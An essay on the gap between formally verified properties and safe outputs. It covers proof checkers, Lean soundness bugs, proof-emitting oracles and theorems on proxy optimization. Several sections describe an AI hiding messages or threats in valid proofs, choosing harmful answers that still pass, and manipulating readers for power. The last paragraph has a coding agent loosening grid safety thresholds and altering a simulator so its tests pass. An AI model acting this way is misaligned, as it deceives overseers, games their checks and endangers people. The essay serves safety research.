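# The specification gap between a verified property and a safe output

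## What a checker confirms and what it leaves open

Formal verification means proving, in a language a machine can check, that a program, a design or a piece of mathematics has a stated property. Programmers use it on software that must not fail, and mathematicians use it to confirm proofs too long for a referee to read. Some AI researchers also see it as a way to use powerful AI systems that nobody fully trusts. The AI submits its work with a proof, a small program checks the proof, and people use only the work that passes. A successful check still leaves the specification gap, which consists of outputs that meet every specified condition but are unsafe to use.

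An output is whatever the AI hands over, such as a proof, a program, a design or a plan. A property, usually written φ, is a precise condition that an output either meets or fails. For example, "every number in the list is at least as large as the one before it" is a property, but "the list is useful" isn't one until somebody defines "useful" precisely. A specification is the full set of properties that people require of an output, written in a formal language. Joining properties with "and" gives a single property, so φ can also stand for a whole specification.

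A proof is a finite chain of statements, each of which is a stated assumption or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. A checker is a program that accepts the output only if every step obeys the rules and the last statement is the claim that the output meets φ. Checking the chain is mechanical, though finding it may take years of work or a great deal of computing.

### Why the author of a proof does not matter

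*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return each answer with a witness, which is evidence that makes the answer easy to check. One example tests whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, is bipartite. A graph is bipartite if each point can be coloured red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program replies only yes or no, so a user who doubts the program can't check the answer from its reply. A certifying program also returns the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of lines if the answer is no. Colours must alternate along a loop, so in an odd loop two joined points would have the same colour. The user can confirm either witness without knowing how the program found it or whether the program is generally reliable.

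Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the idea to code from untrusted sources. The operating system's kernel publishes a safety policy, the program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* points out that tampering doesn't defeat the check, because most changes to the code or proof make it fail, and any altered code that still passes also obeys the policy. The check therefore doesn't rely on the author's competence or motives, which makes it attractive when the author is an AI. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* notes that a language model's high average score doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct, whereas a sound verifier provides a guarantee for every input because no model can get it to accept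 an incorrect answer.

Users still have to trust the checker, but a checker can be small. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) proposes one that does no searching and has no clever shortcuts, so that a person can read and understand all of its code. This was a demanding standard at the time. Pollack reports the computer scientist J Moore's remark that for years the code of an early prover called NQTHM was longer than all the proofs anyone had checked with it, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs. Modern checkers can be far shorter. The summary of a talk by the physicist Max Tegmark, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), puts the checking at 300 lines of Python.

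Mathematicians already rely on this kind of trust. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes researchers on the Navier–Stokes equations who use a Lean check as a time-stamp, to claim the theorem before they write the explanation for human readers.

### Sorting three numbers

Suppose a person wants the list [3,1,2] in ascending order but specifies only that each element is no larger than the next. The list [1,2,3] passes. The empty list also passes, because it has no neighbouring pair that could be out of order, as do [0,0,0], [7] and [−5,40]. Infinitely many lists pass, but the person wanted only one of them. A checker should still accept a proof that the empty list is in order, because the proof is valid.

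To fix this, *Sorting*, a chapter of the University of Maryland's course notes for the verification language Dafny, requires every value k to occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input. For [3,1,2], the output must therefore contain one 1, one 2, one 3 and nothing else. Six lists satisfy this requirement: [1,2,3], [1,3,2], [2,1,3], [2,3,1], [3,1,2] and [3,2,1]. The order clause rules out the last five because each has a number followed by a smaller one, so [1,2,3] is the only output allowed.

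People rarely want one list sorted, though. They want a program that sorts any list, and then the output is the program. Software Foundations' *Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), defines a correct sorting algorithm f by the condition

∀ℓ: Permutation(ℓ, f(ℓ)) ∧ sorted(f(ℓ)).

The specification requires that, for every list ℓ, the result is a rearrangement of ℓ and is in order. This determines the result for every input, but many different programs can satisfy it. One tries every ordering of the list until it finds the sorted one. With three elements, that takes at most six attempts. With twenty, it can take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that tested a billion orderings a second could need 77 years. Another program sorts quickly but also deletes the user's files. (Functions in Rocq's own language cannot touch files, but programs in most everyday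 languages can.) Both programs pass because the specification concerns only the returned list. The textbook describes time and memory use but openly leaves them out of its proofs. A person could add a limit on running time and a frame condition, which is a clause stating what the program must leave unchanged, but they would first have to recognize the need for each.

People can partly check the specification itself. Princeton University's *Sort*, an earlier version of the textbook chapter, defines "sorted" once in terms of neighbours and once in terms of any two positions in the list, and has the student prove that the two definitions agree. The Maryland notes prove that the smallest element of an ordered list comes first, which any sensible definition should imply. Exercises like these catch slips in writing a definition. They would not have caught the missing clause about equal counts,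 because the empty list satisfies both definitions of "sorted" and [0,0,0] has its smallest element first. The example supports the Princeton chapter's statement that "you can't prove that you have the right specification", because every such exercise compares one formal statement with another, while the mistake is a mismatch between the formal statement and what somebody wanted.

### Passing outputs and safe outputs

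Let Pass(φ) be the set of all outputs that meet φ, and let Safe(c) be the set of all outputs that are safe to use in circumstances c. The specification gap is what remains of the first set after removing the second:

Gap(φ, c) = Pass(φ) \ Safe(c).

The gap is empty exactly when every output that passes the check is safe in context c. Suppose a hospital sorts its waiting patients by urgency, and the checker confirms only that the output list is in order. An empty list passes this check, but it is in the gap because staff who rely on it will treat nobody.

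The context c matters because an output's safety depends on how it is used. The program that tries every ordering is harmless as a joke in a lecture but hazardous in a collision-warning system. A list of home addresses in street order can help both a postal worker and a stalker. A program that loses a few bytes of memory at each use works well enough for an afternoon but crashes a server that runs it for months. In each example, φ and its proof stay the same across both uses.

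In the main case study in Necula's paper, an untrusted supplier provides a hand-written machine-code routine that adds up the integers in a list. The host's policy requires the routine to read only permitted memory and to leave an integer in the result register, but it does not require that integer to be the sum. A routine that always returned 0 would pass, and so would one that never finished, since the guarantee about the result applies only if the program terminates. There may well be no specification gap for a host that fears only corrupted memory, but there is a large one for an accountant who is going to use the total. Necula makes clear that in his scheme the host decides what counts as safe and has to trust its own policy as well as the checker.

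Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions among components that all meet their requirements. Their examples include the crash of Air France 447, the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket and the banking collapse of 2008. They trace many such failures to people who drew the system's boundary too narrowly, around the mechanism and its immediate users, and overlooked the surrounding society. These examples come from engineering in general rather than formal verification, but a specification also sets a boundary, and a proof that an output meets φ covers nothing outside it.

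### The argument in three steps

1. Acceptance by a correct checker establishes φ, and whatever follows from φ together with the stated assumptions.
2. For most outputs worth asking for, safety does not follow from φ and those assumptions.
3. So for most outputs worth asking for, acceptance does not establish safety.

Premise 1 is a matter of logic. Let Γ be the stated assumptions and y the output. A valid proof shows that φ(y) is derivable from Γ (written Γ ⊢ φ(y)), and in a sound logic φ(y) is then true wherever Γ is true. φ can imply much more than it states. The sorting specification, for instance, has no clause about length, but it implies that the output is exactly as long as the input. Still, some properties of the output do not follow from φ. Pollack cautions that people specify anything physical with respect to some model of the world, and that no model is complete. A theorem about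 a machine therefore applies to the real machine only with further statements about the world, which engineers call domain assumptions.

The dispute is about premise 2. In any single case, it is enough to find one possible output that meets φ but does harm in a world where the assumptions hold, such as the file-deleting sorter. People who reject the premise reply that the specification was carelessly written, and that with enough effort somebody can write a φ that guarantees safety. For sorting they have a strong case, since the two missing clauses are easy to name. For a new drug or an economic plan they are much harder to name, and nobody has a general method for listing them. The premise depends on the qualifiers "most" and "worth asking for", and logic alone cannot settle how often it holds.

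This does not imply that an accepted output is dangerous, or even likely to be. The gap can contain billions of outputs and the accepted one can still be safe. An AI can also produce an output in the gap without malice, through a cursory search or bad luck.

Some recent work claims only premise 1. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, a preprint by Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), proposes that AI systems attach machine-checkable proofs to their outputs. A named authority publishes a condition φ that a computer can always decide, and an input x and output y are "φ-compliant" if and only if φ(x, y) = 1. In the paper, "compliance" means only this yes-or-no relation. The correctness of the specification and the authenticity of the inputs are out of scope. In tax computation, one of the paper's case studies, a return based on forged receipts can therefore be φ-compliant, because the arithmetic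 follows the published rules. So can a return that follows a rule the authority wrote down wrongly. The proposal also has users commit the query, specification, output, proof, checker version and time to a permanent ledger before they act. This lets an auditor establish who relied on what, but it does not reduce the set of outputs that pass.

Premise 2 fails for some outputs, most clearly for a bare yes or no. For example, a person might fix a mathematical statement and ask only whether it is true. The AI must supply a proof of the statement or of its negation. The checker verifies the proof and discards it, so the person sees only "yes" or "no". If the logic is consistent, only one of these answers can pass, so the AI can choose only whether to answer and can't hide anything in the output's wording or design. If the person can safely know the fact and act on it, there is no gap between the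 verified property and a safe output.

Discarding the proof after checking it matters because the choice of proof can carry a message. A bipartite graph in k separate pieces has 2ᵏ valid 2-colourings, all of which would pass the check, so a program that shows the user its colouring could convey a k-bit message by choosing among them. Proofs usually leave far more freedom than colourings do. This freedom is the starting point for objections to proof-emitting oracles, which are proposed question-answering AIs that must attach a checkable proof to every answer.

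### Faulty checkers and false proofs

The discussion so far assumes a correct checker, which rejects any false proof because such a proof contains an illegal step. A different kind of problem arises if a fault in the checker causes it to accept a false proof.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file three days later to a short proof of False, the statement from which every other statement follows, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. The release note, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), confirms that a malicious program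 could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. Six days before that release, the developers had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026)).

Parts other than the kernel can also let a false proof through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof. The flaw was in a function for slicing strings of text. It mattered because Lean can let a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so the user must also trust the compiler.

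Whether the output has a valid proof of φ distinguishes a checker fault from a specification gap. Kumar's file contained no valid proof, so the checker was at fault. The file-deleting sorter has a valid proof, so the problem is in φ. A second, independently written checker is a good but imperfect defence against faults in the first. An external checker for Lean called nanoda did not share the July bug, but Kumar showed that a single file could exploit Lean's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda together. Adding checkers does not help with a specification gap, because every checker that works correctly accepts the file-deleting sorter.

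The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem statement means, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. Under its strictest procedure, a person writes the statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, confirms that it proves that exact statement, and replays it through the kernel. The manual lists the assumptions that remain even then, the last of which is that the person made no error in the statement. No tool could remove that assumption, for a reason Pollack gave in 1997. A machine can decide whether a file is a genuine derivation, but whether the derived formula means what people claim is an informal question, because one side of the comparison exists only in people's heads.

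*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and partly proved correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem would also hold for a pair of programs that left every file unchanged and compressed nothing. In the test, another AI agent attacked the code for a weekend. In more than 105 million runs it found no memory fault in the verified code, which is a remarkable result for software of this type. It also found two bugs, and neither was caused by a fault in the proof checker. One was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program depends on. The proofs about lean-zip were valid, but they assumed that the runtime works correctly. The other bug was in the part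 of lean-zip that reads archive files, for which nobody had stated a theorem. A 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

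## The objection to AI systems that must prove their answers

An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, appeals to people who want the benefits of a very capable AI without letting it act in the world. The case for a proof-emitting oracle rests on three premises:

1. The AI affects the world only through its answers (confinement).
2. People see and use an answer only after a correct checker has accepted a proof that it meets φ (checking).
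3. Every answer that meets φ is safe to use (sufficiency).

If all three premises hold, nobody needs to trust the AI or know what it is trying to do. The sufficiency premise means that there is no specification gap, and most of the lasting objections are to this premise.

### Wishes granted to the letter

The best-known attack on sufficiency is a thought experiment that doesn't involve proofs or AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute now called MIRI, imagines the Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless the outcome the user specified occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. If outcome o would otherwise have had probability p(o), and the device resets time after it with probability r(o), then the final outcome is o with probability proportional to p(o) ×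 (1 − r(o)). For example, if heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1%, a fair coin ends up tails with odds of 99 to 1.

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is trapped inside. The device doesn't understand English, so the user scans a photo of her and sets the device so that a reset is less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. This result is unsurprising under the formula, because a gas explosion isn't very improbable in a burning building and moves her much farther than walking out of the door would.

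The user then tries a patch that penalizes scattering the building's materials over too large a volume, but the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that people reject such plans by looking ahead to the consequences, while each patch records only one of those judgements. A human rescuer needs no patches, because blowing up the building would never occur to them. After ruling out death, the user would have to rule out injuries and trauma, then settle trade-offs such as whether the family dog may die in the rescue. The list is finite but very long, and Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

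"The mother is at least a hundred metres from the building" is a legitimate property, and a checker would be right to accept a valid proof that the explosion would achieve it. The Outcome Pump has no malice and makes no mistakes, so a better-behaved device or a more careful checker would not have saved her.

The strong conclusion about an entire morality depends on how much the device can do. The Outcome Pump can bring about nearly any physically possible event. Yudkowsky exempts genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent, and the sorting example supports that exemption. Two clauses fully specify the list that a sorting program returns, and if the program can't access files or the network, it has few other effects to worry about. The objection gets stronger as the request gets broader and the output can affect the world in more ways.

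In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as a claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, which he denies having argued. His point concerns algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of what people value. The difference matters for verification because the checker tests only what the user wrote down, even though the AI might understand exactly what the user wanted.

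### An AI that only answers questions

*Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) is Yudkowsky's reply to the recurring suggestion that an AI that only answers questions would need no goals and so wouldn't need good ones. He argues that finding answers requires strong optimization towards some target, because the AI has to gather information, choose methods and pick one response out of an enormous number of possible ones. A badly chosen target could lead it to fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easily answered questions.

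Yudkowsky also asks whether the oracle considers the consequences of people having its answer, and whether it cares about them the way people do. An oracle that did neither could give a true answer without warning anyone about its consequences, but one that did both would already have the humane values its designers hoped it wouldn't need.

Yudkowsky also criticizes confinement. A clever enough AI might manipulate the people who read its answers, so some proposals give the AI the goal of having no effect on the world except through those answers. He replies that no physical object can meet this condition. A spinning hard drive shifts matter outside the room by whole neutron diameters, and chaotic processes can amplify such shifts. If the designers attach an infinite penalty to any effect, every option carries the same penalty and the AI has no basis for choosing among them. He argues that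 building an oracle that behaves as its designers imagine is a hard problem of the same kind as building an AI with good values, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

A proof requirement weakens the part of this argument that concerns goals. If confinement, checking and sufficiency all hold, a badly motivated oracle can at worst withhold its answers. If sufficiency fails, the oracle's goals matter again because they influence which of the answers that pass the check people receive.

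In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took oracles more seriously as a safety measure and examined ways to control them. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contains an argument that conflicts with Yudkowsky's conclusion about wishes. Libertarians and communists would want to give an autonomous AI very different values, but they could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. On this view, a safe oracle needs a far shorter description than a safe autonomous AI because the description can leave out most of what people disagree about.

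This is a good argument about the oracle's own conduct, but a weaker one about what people do with its answers. The same paper warns that an oracle could trick people with brilliant technology that contains undetectable "poison pills". Even if a blueprint accurately describes a machine that does everything the customer asked for, the machine can still contain a poison pill. The paper also considers limiting the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". That would slow any attempt at persuasion, but the oracle could still push human development in a particular direction through the content of its answers.

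The paper proposes random testing as one safeguard. People ask only questions they could eventually solve themselves. After the oracle has answered, they pick perhaps a thousand answers at random and check them exhaustively. If all thousand are right, the error rate is probably below about 0.3%, since a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Up to 300 of 100,000 answers could still be wrong at that rate. Proof checking is stronger because it covers every answer. But both methods compare an answer with the question, and neither would catch a side effect nobody had thought to ask about.

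In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that people could get useful work even from an untrustworthy oracle by asking questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. His main example is mathematics, where an oracle might find a proof using insight that no human has, and people could still check it mechanically. The suggestion would also work for a drug or a machine only if people could easily verify everything they need the drug or machine to do and to avoid doing.

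### True answers chosen to do harm

Paul Christiano, later a prominent researcher in AI alignment, had already examined this in two forum posts. His *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) considers a dangerous AI whose every message must pass an automatic filter. If a problem has only one verifiably correct answer, people can release that answer once it passes, but if there are several, the AI gains some influence by choosing which one to provide.

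*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the sequel, describes a genie that is far smarter than all human scientists combined and wants to destroy civilization. The genie could supply a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and encode in it a threat that tricks the reader into giving the genie more power. It could also supply a program that correctly predicts the motions of galaxies but is itself a destructive AI. Both answers are correct, so a filter that tests for correctness would accept them. A comment under the post describes the danger as correct information in which every other degree of freedom has been "optimized against you".

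Christiano separates the danger that a hostile AI will choose a harmful answer from the danger that even a randomly chosen answer would be harmful. If almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity, a cure picked at random would probably kill people too, although nobody had selected it to harm them. A random pick is dangerous only if harmful answers are common among those that pass, whereas a hostile AI needs to find only one.

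So the two dangers call for different precautions. Demanding a unique answer keeps the AI from choosing a harmful answer over a safe one, but it doesn't protect people who ask for something whose ordinary solutions are deadly. They need a better specification or a different request. The Outcome Pump is closer to the cancer cures than to the genie, since it causes harm without searching for it.

Christiano also proposed a way to extract answers that the AI had not hand-picked. He later marked the scheme as not working, after readers objected to its assumptions about how a rational AI would respond to rewards and punishments. The distinction between the two dangers still holds, because it depends on which answers satisfy the constraints, not on how anyone obtains them.

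### What a proof of friendliness would have to prove

In the first of his posts, Christiano proposed a more ambitious use than cures or theorems. People would ask the dangerous AI to design a friendly one, meaning an AI with humane goals that it keeps as it changes itself. An automatic test would release the design only if it was "certifiably friendly". In the discussion, he defended the quarantine around the AI but conceded that the friendliness test was the weak point.

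Yudkowsky criticized that weak point in a reply beneath the post. He thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it made was friendly, yet still be unable to build a friendly AI directly. The proof techniques he had in mind would preserve the programmers' good intentions while the AI was being built and while it modified itself, but would not create good intentions where there were none.

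The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. Suppose an AI, X₀, rewrites itself n times, producing X₁, …, Xₙ. If X₀ is friendly and every rewrite preserves friendliness, then Xₙ is friendly too. Yudkowsky wanted proofs for the rewrites because even a tiny chance of corruption at each step adds up over a billion steps. The friendliness of X₀ has to come from programmers who have good intentions and succeed in building what they intended. A hostile AI that hands over a finished program provides no such starting point.

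One reader pointed out that a machine could still check whether the submitted program results from a known-friendly program X through a sequence Y of steps that preserve friendliness. A hostile AI could do the laborious work of finding Y. But people would need X before they could use the test, and finding X is most of the original problem.

Christiano answered that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof, since checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. He thought the approach depended on whether people had a formal language that could express friendliness and in which a superhuman AI could find proofs. He allowed that this might be as hard as the original problem. The two disagreed about how useful proofs written by a hostile AI would be, but neither thought a proof could replace a definition of friendliness.

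Even if such a definition exists, it might be wrong. In a 2011 forum comment, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, feared that people would prove a design safe and then discover an error in the proof or in the formal definition of safety behind it. Both kinds of mistake still happened in his own field after decades of research. Another reader objected that proofs about ordinary algorithms seem to fail less often than proofs about encryption. The reply gave two reasons: people can test algorithms and throw out the bad ones before trying to prove anything, and "correct" is easier to formalize than "secure". Friendliness looks even harder to test and formalize than security. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) later made the same point about the limits of proof.

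Dai fears two kinds of error, each of which undermines a different premise. An error in the proof is a failure of checking, but if the formal notion of safety is wrong, even a correct proof doesn't establish that the output is safe, and no checker can repair that.

### Fixed theorems and proposed designs

*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished page from the explanatory website Arbital, uses a dialogue to explore how tightly people would have to restrict an oracle before a determined critic accepted it. Alice, who likes oracles, begins with an AI that only answers questions. As Bob, who doesn't, raises objections, she seals it in a chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation, and limits its answers to a few bits delivered at a fixed time. She would then ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob still refuses, because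 nobody can check the answer and a single false bit could steer the world towards a hostile AI.

In Alice's last version, the AI produces only proofs of theorems that people have fixed in advance. The proofs use Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms for most of mathematics. A verifier reads each proof, outputs 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this complete system might work, because the AI can't obtain a false "yes" from the verifier and the people never see the proof. The one-bit answer alone was not enough to persuade him, since the question about policies had one too.

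Bob concedes that the system might be safe but calls it useless. Alice replies that it could settle whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, and might advance mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years. Bob answers that MIRI's researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true, and that most of their work is thinking up theorems. He says Alice's machine would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead but would advance MIRI's by perhaps a week or a month.

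That complaint applies more to MIRI's kind of research than to software. Programmers often know exactly which theorem they want, for example that a program they have already written never reads memory it shouldn't. They could supply both the program and the theorem and ask the oracle only whether the theorem holds. They would still have to decide whether the property was enough for safety, but the oracle would not have influenced the program's design. This would be valuable, but it would not satisfy Bob, who wants a tool that could protect the world from other AIs.

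Alice then suggests that the oracle could also propose theorems. It might show MIRI the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors that keep its goals. Bob's worry returns, because the oracle now has a rich output channel and many ways to influence the design of future AIs. It could include a hidden trick based on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose.

One of the tricks he lists is Pascal's mugging, in which somebody makes an absurd threat with stakes so enormous that an agent which multiplies stakes by probabilities gives in, however unlikely the threat is. Suppose the oracle proves that its proposed agent passes its goals unchanged to every successor. The theorem could be true even if the agent and all its successors gave in to whoever made the largest threat. A researcher who had asked only about goals being passed on would have no reason to find fault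 with the proof.

### Three kinds of objection to sufficiency

The objections to treating a proof as sufficient for safety are that the specification may omit an effect, that the system may choose a harmful output from those that pass, and that the formal definition of safety may be wrong. To illustrate all three, suppose people ask an oracle for a pesticide and require a proof, within an agreed chemical model, that it kills locusts in under an hour.

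The specification may have no clause about bees, and most compounds that kill locusts so quickly may kill bees as well. The same kind of omission causes the failures of the Outcome Pump and Christiano's cancer cures, and it requires no ill will from the AI. Anyone who thinks of bees can add a clause about them, but Yudkowsky doubts that people can think of everything in time.

Now suppose that nearly every passing compound breaks down within days, but the oracle picks one of the few that build up in drinking water. The harm here comes from the oracle's choice among passing outputs, as it does with the threat hidden in a valid proof or the trick that Bob fears in a proposed agent. People can guard against it by giving the oracle less choice, which helps even if they never discover which effect they overlooked.

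Dai feared that the formal definition of safety would itself be wrong, an error that is harder to notice than a missing requirement. People might require the compound to be "harmless to humans" and define this as causing no deaths within thirty days. A poison that takes longer to kill would meet that definition. In the bee example, a careful reader could see that no clause of the specification mentioned bees. Here the specification contains the word "harmless" and the proof is valid, so a reader has to question the definition to find the mistake.

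The kinds overlap because an oracle can choose a harmful output only if φ allows one, which means φ omits some effect or defines it badly. We can test whether the oracle's choice matters by imagining that the pesticide is picked at random from all the compounds that satisfy φ. If that compound would probably do the same harm, restricting the oracle's choice won't prevent it, and people have to change the specification or drop the request.

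## How the choice among passing outputs changes the risk

An engineer wants a boiler that heats a house, fits in a cupboard and burns no more than a stated amount of gas. The specification φ covers those three points, and a million designs pass. All but 100 include a pressure relief valve, which lets steam out before the boiler can burst. The other 100 are dangerous, so they make up the specification gap. Nobody wrote a clause about the valve because every boiler the engineer had seen came with one.

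A passing design drawn at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. A hostile chooser that can recognize the dangerous designs picks one every time. A chooser that cares only about price does the same if the valve costs enough that the cheapest of the million designs lacks one. It doesn't intend to harm the household, but it omits the valve because the design is cheaper without it and still satisfies φ.

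Let q(y) be the probability that a chooser selects the passing output y. The risk is the sum of q(y) over the outputs in Gap(φ, c). The specification and the circumstances determine which outputs are in the gap, and the chooser determines their probabilities. For a random pick, the risk is the harmful fraction of the passing outputs, h, which is 1/10,000 here. For other choosers, it can be anything from 0 to 1. With the same φ, an experienced heating engineer's risk would be about 0, because they would fit a valve without anyone telling them to.

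A specification can therefore work well for decades and then fail when somebody new chooses among the designs that pass. Its good record depends partly on the habits of the engineers who used it, so that record is weak evidence of how it will work with a system that searches for cheaper designs than any engineer would consider. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, gives another reason not to rely on early tests. It argues that failures caused by an adversary are hard to observe while optimization is weak, partly because the adversary would rather wait until testing is over.

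### Why optimizers strip out what nobody asked for

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the indifferent chooser in an online discussion, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

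An optimizer can change a variable that isn't part of its objective, because the variables compete for the same resources. Money spent on the valve raises the price, so minimizing the price favors removing it. If the valve were free, minimizing the price would favor neither removing it nor keeping it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved when this kind of optimization must do harm. Their model has three parts:

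- A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute people care about. People's utility U(s) rises strictly with every attribute.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C represents limited resources and also rises strictly with every attribute. Each attribute sᵢ has a floor bᵢ that it can't go below.
- The AI gets a proxy, an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and rises strictly with each of those. It moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

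All three functions are continuous. The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Otherwise, the AI could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

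For example, suppose every floor is 0, the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and the system starts with 1 for each of those and 7 each for diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 100 and utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy is only 10 then and can go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are at 0. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own run, utility also rose at first and then fell, and it ended below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

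Their main theorem concerns how bad the result can get. It assumes compactness, which means that for every level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Given compactness, for any level u, however low, and any incomplete proxy, optimization leaves utility at or below u if the floor of even one missing attribute is low enough. Conversely, if compactness fails, an AI can maximize some incomplete proxy without utility falling this way.

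The theorem is about maximizing, but a specification is a pass-or-fail condition, so the theorem doesn't cover a system that stops at the first passing boiler it finds. It matters when a system goes on to make the boiler as cheap, light or quick to build as φ allows, which people very often want.

### When the theorem's conditions fail

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth finds problems with both conditions. One example has two attributes, x and y, neither of which can go below 0. Utility is x + y, a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Optimizing the proxy ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it started at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, but the lower bound of 0 on y is too high for the theorem to guarantee any loss.

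Compactness also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. If utility can't go below some level, the set of feasible states at least that good includes every feasible state, and this set is unbounded because C places no lower limit on the attributes. Neth thinks the condition is too strict, because a proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. To show this, he maps the utility in his example into the range from 0 to 1 while keeping the order of the states. Compactness then fails, but the optimizer still reaches the same bad outcome.

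Sometimes compactness fails and no harm results. In another of Neth's examples, x and y cost the same, y is worth twice as much, and the proxy counts only y. Leaving x out of the proxy does no harm here, because putting everything into y is still the best choice when x is counted.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Since optimization drives the missing attributes to their floors, it must leave people worse off than when they started if this condition holds. I think the boiler fits this condition better than it fits compactness, because today's boilers have valves and no saving on the price makes up for a boiler that bursts.

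Neth also describes a weaker condition, Minimal Balance, which requires only that the best feasible states keep some missing attribute above its floor. Under this condition, optimization does not reach the best result but may still improve on the current state.

These results all concern where optimization ends and don't cover how soon the damage starts. In the recommendation example, moderate optimization was good for everyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep gaining if they revise the proxy at regular intervals, provided that the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Regular revision works better for a recommendation system than for a boiler design that goes straight into production, because the boiler may explode before anyone notices a problem.

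Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, contrast random and competent behaviour more sharply. They study objectives that score outcomes and that people fix in advance. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would get almost no changes accepted. A very capable agent rewarded for reducing outages could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. Under their conditions, a capable enough agent does worse than one that does nothing useful, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want.

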